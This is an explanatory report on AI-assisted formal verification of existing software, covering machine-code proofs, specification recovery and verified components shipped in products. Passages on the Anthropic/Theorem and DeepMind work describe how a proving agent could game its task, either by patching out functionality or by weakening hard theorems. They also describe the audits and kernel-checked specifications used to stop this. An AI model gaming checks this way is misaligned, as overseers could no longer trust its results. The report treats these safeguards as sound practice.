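Translating a program into Rust produces a new program that somebody has to test, install and maintain. Proving the existing program correct needn't produce any new code. If the proof succeeds, the owner of a factory controller gets a guarantee without changing the controller, which avoids most of the work of switching. If a bug makes the proof fail, the owner still has to patch it.

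In October and November 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published AI-written proofs about widely used code. Both proved properties of the compiled machine code, not the source code.

### A bug beneath a verified program

A proof about source code depends on everything that turns the source into a running program. For example, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the version of zlib that Claude wrote and verified in Lean. The author gave a Claude agent the program without its theorems or documentation, so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent's 16 fuzzers ran the program 105 million times over about 19 hours.

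They found no memory faults in the verified code, but found two bugs in the code around it. One was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as obtaining memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, using the extra 24 for its own records. But 64-bit numbers start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so when n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and copies in far more. A 156-byte ZIP file that stated a false size could trigger the bug, which was in every version of Lean 4 at the time.

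The other bug was in the program's ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. It passed the size stated in the file to the runtime without checking it, so a tiny file that listed its contents as several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop.

The verified code did very well, but someone using the program would still have been exposed to both bugs. The runtime bug was in every Lean program that stores an array of bytes, so a single mistake in the trusted computing base can weaken many proofs at once. Proving the finished machine code correct avoids this problem, because the proof also covers the runtime.

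### How to prove machine code

A compiled program is a list of instructions, each of which changes the processor's state in a small, exactly defined way. Here is the earlier `get` function compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design:

```
get: blt  a2, zero, out   # if i < 0, go to out
     bge  a2, a1, out     # if i >= n, go to out
     slli a2, a2, 2       # multiply i by 4
     add  a0, a0, a2      # add that to the array's address
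     lw   a0, 0(a0)       # load the integer stored there
     ret                  # return it
out: li   a0, -1
     ret                  # return -1
```

The registers `a0`, `a1` and `a2` initially hold the array's address, its length n and the position i. The program multiplies i by 4 because each integer takes four bytes.

To prove anything about this code, researchers need a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each instruction does. For instance, `lw` is defined roughly as follows: if the program may read the four bytes at the given address, they go into `a0`; otherwise the program crashes. Researchers could then prove that if `a0` points to n readable integers, the function never crashes, whatever i is.

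The prover works through the instructions using symbols instead of numbers. The processor reaches `lw` only if neither of the first two instructions jumped to `out`, so i is at least 0 and less than n. The address is the start of the array plus 4i, and the four bytes that `lw` reads there lie inside the array.

Unlike the proof about the C version, this proof relies on the model of the processor rather than on the compiler and a mathematical model of C. In principle, the same method also works for old programs whose source code no longer exists.

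### Anthropic and Theorem turn tests into theorems

Proving a whole library correct also requires a specification, and few old libraries have one. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, used existing tests as specifications instead. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continually tests open-source projects on automatically generated inputs, using harnesses that each project supplies. A harness is a short program that feeds a string of bytes to the library. One for a compression library might compress the bytes, decompress the result and report an error if the output differs from the original. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes having Claude prove that such tests pass on every input up to a size limit.

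*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem compile the library and its harness into a single RISC-V program, with sanitizers switched on so that any illegal memory access counts as a crash. Their software generates the entire theorem automatically from this program and Theorem's mathematical models of RISC-V and Linux. The theorem is that the program finishes normally, without a memory violation or a failed check, for every input under 64 MB, every response the modelled operating system might give, and every way of laying out the program's memory. A Claude agent writes the proof, and Rocq's kernel accepts or rejects it.

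If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the software generates a new theorem about the patched program for the agent to prove. The agent could cheat by patching out functionality, because a program that does nothing never crashes. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every patch.

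The work took a few weeks and produced proofs for 239 harnesses, or entry points, in 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs if the theorem, the models and the kernel are right.

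During this work, Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Others appeared only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely test but a proof must cover.

Claude also proved some properties well beyond the absence of crashes. It showed that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published standard for the format. In another experiment, it wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust and proved that the interpreter follows a formal definition of Python's behaviour. Anthropic compared this interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs, and the two agreed on 99.95% of them. The other 850 or so were known edge cases.

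### What the 239 proofs leave out

The models cover only single-threaded programs that include all their libraries in a single file. OpenNET lists multithreading, libraries loaded while a program runs, and faulty hardware among the remaining risks. Browsers and most server software use many threads, so the method can't yet handle them as whole programs.

The verified programs also differ from the ones people run. Most phones and servers have ARM or Intel processors, and their software normally runs without sanitizers, which slow it down. Anyone using an ordinary build of a verified library therefore still has to trust the compiler.

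Claude failed to prove some libraries correct. Anthropic is publishing the theorems Claude could not prove, so 239 is the number of successes, not attempts. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof applies to the patched version, and users benefit only once the maintainers accept the patch. Judging by how slowly maintainers have dealt with Glasswing's reports, that could take a while.

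Lim and colleagues object that a harness makes a poor specification because it uses the library in only one way. They illustrate this with an invented library whose function `h_read` copies the next part of a stream. The function should never copy more than the bytes that remain, but it mistakenly limits each request to the total size of the stream. If a program requests 40 bytes of a 64-byte stream and then another 40, the second request runs from position 40 to position 80, 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, from the start, when the bytes remaining equal the total size. Claude could therefore validly prove that the harness never crashes, but ordinary programs that read in pieces would still hit the bug.

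This seems right, so it would be misleading to call all 123 libraries verified. For 29 libraries, Lim and colleagues have written broader harnesses that make any legal sequence of calls instead of a fixed one. Proofs with these harnesses are harder because the sequences can be arbitrarily long. Some old programs have no harness, and someone has to decide what they are supposed to do before anyone can prove that they do it.

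### AlphaProof Code and Signal

DeepMind focused on a single program, libsignal, and proved much more about it. Libsignal is the reference implementation of the protocol used by Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Researchers had already proved properties of the protocol's design, but a coding error can make a sound design insecure.

Connecting a design to its code takes an additional proof. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how a blockchain's developers used Rocq to prove that a model of their balance checks was sound. Within a few weeks, this work revealed a bug in the design, before anyone had written the code. The proof applied only to the model until the developers later proved that the C++ function was equivalent to it.

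*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes making this connection for Signal down to machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that nearly all phones use. The proofs cover the handshake that starts a conversation and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the encryption keys as the conversation goes on. They establish authentication, the secrecy of the handshake, forward secrecy (someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation can become secure again after its keys are stolen).

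People guide one AI agent in writing the specifications and approve the specifications it produces. Other agents work on the proofs by themselves, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification. Without that rule, an agent could weaken a difficult statement until it was easy to prove.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, although the summary accompanying *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the figure as over three million. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust. One person could read those in 52 hours at 500 lines an hour, but mathematical definitions are much denser than ordinary code, so a careful review would probably take several times as long. The trusted part is also about three times as long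 as seL4's C code, though the processor definitions should be reusable for other ARM programs.

DeepMind also tested whether the system could recognise insecure code. It put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and both times the agents produced a checked proof that the copy was insecure (Schock 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). Such a proof is better evidence of insecurity than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough.

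The proofs cover only part of libsignal. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), DeepMind verified a small test program, built from the library, that sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. It excludes group chats and the Signal app itself. The test program does use the library's code unmodified, and Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

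### Does the effort grow with the square of the size?

Both projects dealt with fairly small programs. Whether anyone can verify a large one depends on how quickly the work grows. The rule in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* combines two findings, mostly from seL4: the length of a proof grew with the square of the length of its specification, and the specification grew in proportion to the code. If seL4 took 20 person-years for 10,000 lines, then n lines take

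20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years.

| Lines of code | Person-years without AI | With a tenfold speed-up | With a hundredfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 40 million (Linux) | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |

Under this rule, a tenfold speed-up allows only about three times as much code to be verified with the same effort, because the square root of 10 is about 3.2. The essay used 7,500 person-years, an estimate of the work that had gone into Linux by 2008, as the most effort anyone might put in. It forecast that AI would make verification 3 to 10 times faster over the next few years, and concluded that only projects well below 500,000 lines were realistic.

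That speed-up now looks much too low. Anthropic's post has 15 authors. Even if all of them had worked on nothing else for eight weeks, they would have spent 120 person-weeks, or about two and a half working days on each of the 239 proofs. DeepMind's technical report has nine authors, and the process took four weeks, according to Schock. Nine people working full-time for four weeks is about 0.7 person-years, or roughly a thirtieth of the effort that seL4's proof took. These comparisons somewhat overstate AI's advantage, because they leave out the cost of computing and the earlier work on tools and processor models, and because proving that a program doesn't crash is much easier than proving that it does everything its specification requires, as the seL4 team did. But such a large difference would be hard to explain without a speed-up well above tenfold.

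The results are much weaker evidence on whether proof length grows with the square of program size. Proof length is a poor guide to difficulty, since a typical Anthropic proof establishes far less than seL4's but is about three times as long, going by Kleppmann's figure of 23 lines of proof per line of C for seL4. Comparing programs of different sizes in the same study would help. If 18,000 instructions need 600,000 lines of proof, then 36,000 should need 2.4 million if the length grows with the square, and 1.2 million if it grows in proportion. Outsiders could make this comparison, because Anthropic is publishing proofs for the libraries that needed no patches.

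For large programs, how quickly verification effort grows with program size matters more than how much AI speeds up the work. With a thousandfold speed-up, verifying Linux would still take 320,000 person-years if effort grew with the square of program size, but only 80 if it grew in proportion to size.

Engineers might keep effort from growing with the square of a program's size by dividing the program into parts. Ten parts of 10,000 lines each would take 200 person-years by hand instead of 2,000, if each part had a fixed interface and engineers could prove it without looking inside the others. The parts of old programs often depend on each other too much for this. In seL4, one small change broke properties that much of the proof relied on. Anthropic's method doesn't yet take full advantage of dividing programs either. Lim and colleagues list reusing proofs of shared libraries among the improvements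 still to come.

Linux would be difficult to prove correct even with a much faster prover, because many processors and threads work on the same data at once. According to the essay, the multi-core version of seL4 was still unverified because researchers lacked good ways of reasoning about such systems.

### When the code changes

A theorem about machine code applies to one exact program. If a developer adds an instruction to `get`, the functions stored after it move to new addresses, and every jump to them changes. A new compiler version can rearrange the entire program even when nobody has edited the source.

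Proofs about source code are less sensitive, but they also break. Slides from Lean (2026) report that Z3, de Moura's earlier automatic prover, caught thousands of defects at Microsoft but was too fragile for verifying whole programs because minor code edits broke its proofs. According to the note *formal verification goes mainstream 2026*, companies considered proofs about code that changed every day too expensive to maintain, except for high-value targets such as cryptography.

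AI could make it affordable to prove a program correct again after every change. Anthropic's agent already does this whenever it patches a library. The proof also has to be quick enough to keep up with releases. If it took three days, a library released monthly could delay each release until the proof was ready. A browser released twice a week would have hardly any time to spare, and an urgent security fix would have to go out before its proof was finished.

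When a program changes, the amount of work people have to do depends on whether its specification changes too. If a developer makes a compression program faster, a harness that compresses and decompresses data still works as a test, so the agent can prove the new version without help. If Signal changed its handshake, someone would have to write and approve a new statement of what the handshake guarantees. For open-source software, this work is done mostly by the maintainers, though all users benefit.

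Old equipment avoids most of this trouble. If nobody has altered a controller's firmware for ten years, one proof lasts as long as the firmware does. Proof could therefore be most useful where frequent patching is least practical. But neither Anthropic nor DeepMind worked on this kind of software. Firmware runs on many kinds of processor, each needing its own model, and the model would also have to describe the motors and sensors that the firmware controls. Firmware also rarely comes with a fuzzing harness that anyone could turn into a theorem.

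## Working out what old software is supposed to do

Before anyone can prove that a factory controller works correctly, someone has to specify what it should do for every combination of sensor readings and operator commands. The engineers who knew may have retired. Some of their knowledge survives in emails, bug reports and the habits of the people who run the machine, but in some cases nobody ever decided what the controller should do.

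### When a bug becomes a requirement

Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed that once a program has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody depending on it, whatever the documentation promises. Programmers call this Hyrum's law. A specification of what the designers intended can therefore leave out behaviour that users now need.

In a well-known example, Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, which it was not. Excel stores each date as a number of days, with 1 January 1900 as day 1, and it counts the nonexistent 29 February 1900 as day 60, so the number for every later date is one too high. It stores 1 January 2000 as 36,526, which a corrected program would read as 2 January. The mistake came from Lotus 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet of the 1980s, and Microsoft copied it so that the two programs would number dates the same way. Microsoft has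 kept the false leap day for decades because removing it would disrupt dates in existing spreadsheets.

Someone who wrote a specification from a calendar would get this wrong, and an AI agent that "fixed" the code to match would do real damage. The extra day is there because of the history of a rival product that hardly anyone still uses. As with the half cent that COBOL drops, the code alone wouldn't show whether anyone needed it.

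### What can be proved without knowing the intent

No date function should crash or read memory it shouldn't, so a prover can rule out both faults without any information about Lotus. This is largely why Anthropic could generate its no-crash theorems automatically. But proving functional correctness, which means that the program computes the right result, requires a decision about whether to treat 1900 as a leap year.

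Even "never stops" can be the wrong requirement, since some controllers shut down deliberately when a sensor reading makes no sense. A program can also satisfy a generic property or a bad specification and still do something dangerous. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) gives the example of a service specified to take a line of input, parse it and execute it. Engineers could verify that the service does this without considering whether it should run commands from unknown senders.

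In *Specifications Don't Exist* (Galois, 2025), Mike Dodds writes that when he asks clients for a specification, some give him two slides and others 7,000 pages of prose. When his team finds that the system contradicts the document, the client may reply that it doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago. If he asks whether the specification should allow some unusual behaviour, they often haven't thought about it. Dodds thinks compilers and microkernels are easier to specify because they have a clear boundary, their users agree on what they should do, and their specifications stay much the same when the code changes.

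The PDF document format has been hard to specify, even though it has a published standard and many working readers. People blame the reader when a file won't open, so each reader repairs faulty files in a slightly different way. Galois spent several years on a formal description of PDF, working with the association that maintains the standard. The description didn't match what existing readers do or settle what they should do. Most files in a large collection were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Engineers could still prove that a PDF reader has no memory faults, because the proof doesn't require agreement on what counts as a valid PDF.

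### The Cyberpocalypse exchange

The comments under *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* include a 2026 argument about how much it matters to know what old software is supposed to do. (The "cyberpocalypse" is a feared collapse of internet security once AI makes hacking cheap.) The essay's author calls it foolish to pay a few people to have AI generate verified Lean replacements for popular open-source programs, because those programs depend on decades of "latent folklore knowledge" in email chains, issue threads and tweets. An agent without that context wouldn't know what the software was meant to do, and the people who operate it might not know either. The author would rather pay for experts to harden systems already in use.

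Adam Chlipala, the MIT researcher who expects organisations to regenerate their code routinely, replied that recovering specifications from old code "won't matter much in the long term". His example is the control software for one process in a nuclear power plant, designed decades ago by engineers whose expertise is no longer available. Reconstructing what that program must do would be dangerous, so he would have AI redesign the whole plant, starting from the much simpler goal of producing electricity safely.

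He reasons that a component's specification matters less when the component is internal to a larger system that has been verified as a whole. Suppose a payroll program contains a date function that no other program uses. If engineers prove that the payroll program pays everyone the right amount on the right day, the function can number days in any way, and a mistake in its specification that affected pay would make the larger proof fail. Engineers therefore have fewer old quirks to preserve when they redesign a larger system.

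A third participant thought the author had exaggerated the difficulty. It may be impossible to write down everything Linux should do, but it is easy to specify a sandbox with the rule that no program inside it can write to a file outside. The participant proposed proving that a small set of patches makes Linux obey this rule, and preferably also that the patched version otherwise behaves like the old one on almost all inputs. The second proof would cover Linux's quirks without anyone having to list them.

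The rule as worded would still let a program read every password on the machine, though a rule about reading wouldn't be hard to add. A bigger obstacle, which the commenter acknowledged, was that nobody had released a complete machine-readable model of any hardware in production use. The approach also stops only harm that crosses the sandbox boundary, so even a perfect sandbox wouldn't prevent a payroll program from underpaying people.

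### Could owners regenerate everything?

Chlipala's wider argument is the best reason to think that entrenched code will stop being a problem, but it depends on having specifications precise enough to regenerate every program from. He illustrates the precision needed by imagining a government that hires two rival contractors. One writes the specification, and the other may deliver any program that satisfies it, however unhelpful. The first contractor therefore has to assume the least charitable reading. If the specification rules out unhelpful programs even then, the government can safely give it to a succession of contractors, or to an AI. Chlipala doubts that English is precise enough for this, so he wants specifications written in formal logic.

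He also recalls that when he began graduate school, nearly everyone assumed that serious programming tools had to support Intel's x86 processors. Then phones and web applications arrived, and developers built most of their software from scratch within a few years, without AI. This is good evidence that a new generation of software can appear quickly, but weaker evidence that the old one goes away, because phones and websites mostly developed alongside x86 programs, many of which are still running.

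The argument is strongest where one organisation controls all the software involved, such as a company's internal web applications. It is weaker for regulated products, because a regenerated program is a complete rewrite and has to be certified as one. If certifying an infusion pump's software takes a year, generating the code overnight saves little time. Regulators may come to accept proofs in place of some tests, but somebody would still have to check the software with the actual pump because, as the National Academies note, a formal model may not capture hardware, older software modules or other physical parts.

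Physical systems also take a long time to rebuild. Two reactors completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 each took about ten years to build. AI might design a better plant in a week, but existing plants will run for decades, and their control software has to suit the pumps and valves already installed. Chlipala may be right about the long term, but replacing today's power stations could take most of the century.

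When several vendors' products have to work together, no single owner can redesign the whole system. The Cyberpocalypse essay mentions military equipment that has to communicate with devices from other vendors, who have no incentive to cooperate. Spreadsheets have a milder version of this problem. Microsoft could regenerate Excel with a correct calendar, but it couldn't change its customers' files or the other companies' programs that read them.

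So regeneration could greatly raise the retrofit rate for some software but barely change it for the equipment that is already slowest to retire. Even a company that controls all its own programs needs a specification before it can regenerate them for the first time. It has to recover much of that specification from the old system unless it is also willing to redesign its business.

### Recovering specifications with AI

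Early attempts to have AI do this were disappointing. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes asking Claude to specify part of Etcd, a database that runs on several servers. TLA+ is a language for describing how a system may change from one state to the next. Etcd's servers use a published method called Raft to stay in agreement, and Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the Raft paper, with very little about Etcd. Leading models showed the same weakness on SysMoBench, a benchmark from the same team. According to *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), they scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the real system's behaviour.

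The team then built a tool that does much better, described in *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026). Its AI agents read a program's code, comments, issue threads and revision history, and write down invariants, which are rules the system must never break. They must cite evidence for each invariant. Next they write a TLA+ model of the program, record runs of the real program and check that the model allows them. A model checker then searches the model's possible states for one that breaks an invariant. If it finds one, the agents try to reproduce the fault in the real program. If they can't, they look for a mistake in the model or the invariant and revise it.

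Specula used the revision history of the database MongoDB to distinguish a deliberate design change from a bug. Raft requires most servers to have saved a write to disk before the system reports it as committed. MongoDB's developers deliberately let users relax this requirement, so that the database can report a write as committed once most servers hold it in memory. This is faster, but a power failure could lose the data. A check against a specification copied from the Raft paper would report this as a bug. Specula found the change in the revision history and wrote a weaker invariant to match.

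Cheng and colleagues ran Specula on 48 open-source systems. The median run cost was $57 per system, and the median time was 3.7 hours. Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The team reported 89, and developers have confirmed 68 so far. On five of the systems, Specula's models got perfect SysMoBench scores, compared with an average of 81% for the same Claude model used on its own.

About 74% of Specula's invariants cited issue trackers, pull requests (proposed code changes and their discussion) or security advisories. This weakens part of the folklore objection, since agents can evidently use folklore that someone has written down publicly. But a factory controller has no public issue tracker, and some of its folklore may exist only in a retired engineer's memory. Galois is working on messier sources, using AI to turn unstructured documentation, policies and vulnerability reports into formal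 specifications for networks.

Specula also recovers much less than a full specification, because it concentrates on how servers or threads coordinate. Even then, its agents had to revise invariants for 36 of the 48 systems. In one networking program, they assumed that a link's two gateways could never both be on standby. The model checker kept finding legitimate exceptions, such as during a handover, and the agents needed four revisions to get the rule right.

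### Specifications that copy the code

An agent that works out a specification from old code may just describe what the code does, bugs included. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a programming contest, where the task was to count the cells in a diamond shape that grows in steps. A correct program returned 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a specification requiring the result to equal that formula, and the verifier accepted it at once. If the programmer had got the formula wrong, a specification copied from the code would still have passed.

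Wang and colleagues then gave three models 903 faulty C programs and their written requirements, without telling the models that the programs were wrong. A specification faithful to the requirements should make verification fail, but each model wrote one for only about a quarter of the programs. For 4% to 9% of the programs, depending on the model, the verifier accepted the faulty code, usually because the specification described the bug as correct behavior. These figures probably understate what AI can do now. The models ran with their reasoning mode off, newer models have come out since, and about a third of GPT-5.5's specifications were too complicated for the automatic check to classify. However, the models had a clear written requirement for each program, which owners of old software often lack.

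*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case where AI formalisation was plainly useful. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this but say it does not show that the code is correct. When a model writes the formal description of the program, the specification and the proof, a checker can confirm only that the three are consistent with one another.

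Tolmach and Klaus illustrate the danger with an algebra example. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 5 × 9 = 45. Researchers gave an AI tool the false claim that 3ˣ⁺² is 51 and asked for a formal version. The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number makes 3ˣ equal 5, so no case could make the formal claim false, and a proof checker would accept it. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that got 89.5% of its graduate-level mathematical statements to compile, although only 60.5% were faithful to the originals.

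Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with this kind of problem, but they cite other researchers' measurements. They recommend translating code into a formal model by fixed rules instead of having a language model interpret it. Differential testing of the formal model against the original program is an easier check. Neither method can show that the specification is what people want, so someone still has to read it. AI reviewers can help, but in one study they missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications.

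The reading needn't cover every line of old code. *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications of individual functions. An owner could also compare a draft specification with years of recorded inputs and outputs, and ask people only about the mismatches. Excel's extra day would show up almost immediately, and someone who remembers Lotus 1-2-3 might be able to explain it.

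## Putting verified components into existing products

Many of the verified components in everyday products are encryption routines, partly because encryption code, unlike most old software, has a published standard that defines the correct output for every input. These routines were drop-in replacements, so the owner could keep the rest of the product, including its unverified code.

Much of the experience with putting verified components into existing products comes from Project Everest. Microsoft Research started it in 2016 with the French institute Inria and Carnegie Mellon University to build verified replacements for the software behind secure web connections. *Project Everest* (Project Everest Team, 2025) found that companies adopted individual parts rather than the whole set.

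### What a replacement has to match

Suppose a product calls the earlier `get` function in a thousand places and its owner wants a proved version. The existing callers pass three arguments and expect a single integer, so a drop-in version has to keep the old name, the old arguments and the ambiguous −1, even though it would be better to report an invalid position separately. It also has to keep the layout of any data that callers read directly.

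HACL*, Everest's library of encryption routines, copies the interface of an older library called NaCl. It can therefore replace other libraries that share that interface, such as Libsodium, according to *HACL*, the 2017 paper about it. Internet standards only partly help with such replacements, because they define the messages that computers exchange but not the names of a library's functions.

Developers rarely consider a slow replacement for existing code. AES-GCM encrypts over 91% of secure web traffic, and Everest's first verified assembly version of it was 6.5 times slower than the version in OpenSSL, the most widely used encryption library. The team eventually ported OpenSSL's code and verified that instead. One researcher believed for two days that the code was wrong in a rare case, then proved it correct. The verified port was at least as fast as the original.

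Mozilla put HACL* into NSS, the encryption library in Firefox. *Shipping (some) HACL*, an engineer's account of the work, explains that the code also had to run on every system NSS supports, including some the researchers had never tried. It had problems on BSD and Solaris at first.

Mozilla's reviewers also had to be able to read and change the code. HACL*'s developers write in F*, a language for proofs, and a tool translates their code into C. Even after improvements, the tool produced clutter such as `(uint32_t)4U` where a person would write `4`, and reviewers accepted code they would have rejected from a colleague. Mozilla also added the proof tools to its automatic build, which rechecked the HACL* proofs whenever a developer submitted a change and confirmed that nobody had edited the C by hand.

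A verified component must also report errors the same way as the code it replaces. Python's developers needed the HACL* library to report running out of memory as an ordinary error. HACL*'s developers had not fully modelled that case, so the Everest team had to revise both the code and the proofs.

### Components that reached many users

| Proved component | What it replaced | Reach | Speed compared with the old code |
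|---|---|---|---|
| HACL* key agreement | C code in Firefox | Well over 100 million users | 29% more operations a second |
| Fiat-Crypto arithmetic | Arithmetic in Google's BoringSSL and in 32-bit Firefox | Billions of users, through Chrome | Nearly 10 times as fast in 32-bit Firefox |
| Amazon's RSA signing | Earlier routines in Amazon's library, AWS-LC | Many Amazon cloud services | 33–94% more signatures a second on Amazon's own processors |
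| EverParse parsers | Hand-written parsers in Microsoft's Azure cloud | Every message through Azure's virtual network | No more than 2% slower, sometimes faster |

The first of these arrived in Firefox 57 in 2017. Mozilla said the new code was almost 20% faster, but its figures show a 29% increase, from 15,100 to 19,500 operations a second. Mozilla's *Performance Improvements via Formally-Verified Cryptography in Firefox* (2020) reports that another HACL* routine later doubled the speed of one kind of encryption. It also gives the Firefox figure for Fiat-Crypto, a generator of arithmetic code that is proved correct, from Adam Chlipala's group at MIT. By 2025, about 17 algorithms in NSS came from HACL*.

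Proof can make code faster because engineers dare to try more. Amazon's engineers said verification gave them the confidence to attempt optimisations they would otherwise have considered too risky, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*

Python adopted HACL* after a security flaw came to light in 2022 in its hashing code, which reduces data to a short fingerprint. By April 2025 Python contained 15,000 lines of verified cryptographic code, according to Protzenko, one of HACL*'s developers. Python doesn't always run that code, though. According to notes in the source of CPython, the standard version of the language, Python uses HACL* for HMAC, a method of authenticating messages, only when OpenSSL's version is missing. In October 2025 the developers fixed a memory leak in the HACL* version. A program with a memory leak fails to release memory, which can happen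 even in memory-safe code.

EverParse shows that the approach can work outside encryption. An engineer describes a message format, and the tool generates verified C code that reads it. Many of Azure's formats had no specification beyond the behaviour of the old code, so the Everest team had to read that code and run extensive differential tests. The work covered more than a hundred kinds of message.

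Microsoft also required that the parsers never read the same part of a message twice, a property the researchers had not planned to prove. Without it, a parser might check a message's length, then read the length again before copying the data, and an attacker who could change the memory between the two reads would bypass the check. The team proved that the parsers had this property. By 2025 the code had run for years without an incident, and nobody had patched the generated C by hand.

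### miTLS and CompCert

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* contrasts these cases with miTLS, an implementation of the TLS encryption protocol that took ten years to develop and that few people use. Its interface is so different from OpenSSL's that developers would have to rewrite their applications to adopt it.

But miTLS never gave OpenSSL's users a fully proved drop-in replacement. The original version had a proof, but its developers wrote it for research, not deployment. Everest's later version produced usable C code, but the team never finished proving the handshake. Microsoft used this later version for a while in its software for the new QUIC protocol, then switched to Schannel, the TLS library already in Windows, once Schannel supported the latest version of TLS.

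CompCert, the verified C compiler, has stayed in a few safety-critical niches. Its compiled programs can be slower, because nobody has verified some of the aggressive optimisations that other compilers use. But Airbus had been compiling flight-control software with optimisation switched off, to keep the machine code easy to check against the source, so CompCert's modest optimisations were an improvement.

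The components that spread were small, had stable interfaces and caused little or no slowdown. Each also had a powerful distributor, such as Mozilla or Microsoft, that could install it on millions of machines without users having to choose it. These conditions seem to have mattered more than the availability of proofs. Cryspen (2023), a French company that develops verified encryption software, said in slides from a talk that almost any modern encryption algorithm probably had a verified implementation already, though usually as research code with an awkward interface. Even so, most programs kept using unverified libraries.

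### Ubuntu's Rust replacements

A powerful distributor can also spread replacements that have not been proved correct. In October 2025 Canonical made two Rust packages the default in Ubuntu 25.10. One is sudo-rs, which replaces `sudo`, the command that lets users act as administrator. The other replaces the core utilities, everyday commands such as `cp` and `date`. Canonical had good reason to start with `sudo`, because in 2021 researchers had found a memory fault in the C version that had gone unnoticed for nearly ten years and let any user of a machine take full control of it.

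The new Rust version of `date` ignored the `-r file` option, which should print the time when a file last changed, and printed the current time instead. Ubuntu's update checker used this option to work out whether a check was due, so some machines stopped looking for updates automatically.

In November 2025 the developers of sudo-rs fixed two security flaws, neither of them a memory fault. One could display a partly typed password if the prompt timed out. sudo-rs also deliberately omits some of the less common features of the C version of `sudo`, so organisations that need them have to keep the C version, which Ubuntu still supplies.

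The `date` bug shows how much behaviour a drop-in replacement has to copy, even for a simple command. A proof would have caught it only if the specification had included `-r`. None of this shows that the switch was a mistake, since the old `sudo` has also had serious flaws.

### What "verified" meant in libcrux

In 2026 a public dispute began over libcrux, a Rust encryption library that people had already installed as verified. Cryspen publishes libcrux, and Firefox, Signal and OpenSSH use it, according to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026). In November 2025 an engineer had reported that it produced different keys from the same starting data on two ARM computers. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) traces the error to unverified code that ran only on systems without a particular processor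 instruction.

In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* described more flaws in Cryspen's libraries. One library numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter, which returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The check meant to prevent repeated numbers compared the counter with a value it could never reach, and a repeated number can let an attacker read messages. In another case, a verified decryption routine correctly reported a malformed message, but the unverified code around it crashed the program instead of passing the error on.

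Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief scientist, who helped create HACL*, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that a proof covers only the verified modules and that bugs usually appear in the code around them. In HACL*'s nine years of use, most of the bugs users found were in its 1,800 lines of unproved support code, which sit beside 135,000 lines of generated code. Researchers also found two errors in its specifications. Bhargavan added that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

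Symbolic Software then published three faults in Cryspen's specifications and proofs. One concerned a step that multiplies a number by 3,329, divides by a power of two and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, a program adds half the divisor before dividing. Cryspen's specification instead always added 1,664, which is half the multiplier, rounded down. With a divisor of 2, it turned 0 into 832.

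The deployed Rust code used the right formula, so an attempt to prove that it matched this specification would have failed. Nobody noticed because Cryspen's build accepted the relevant proof without checking it. The build also skipped, by default, a proof containing the false statement that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit.

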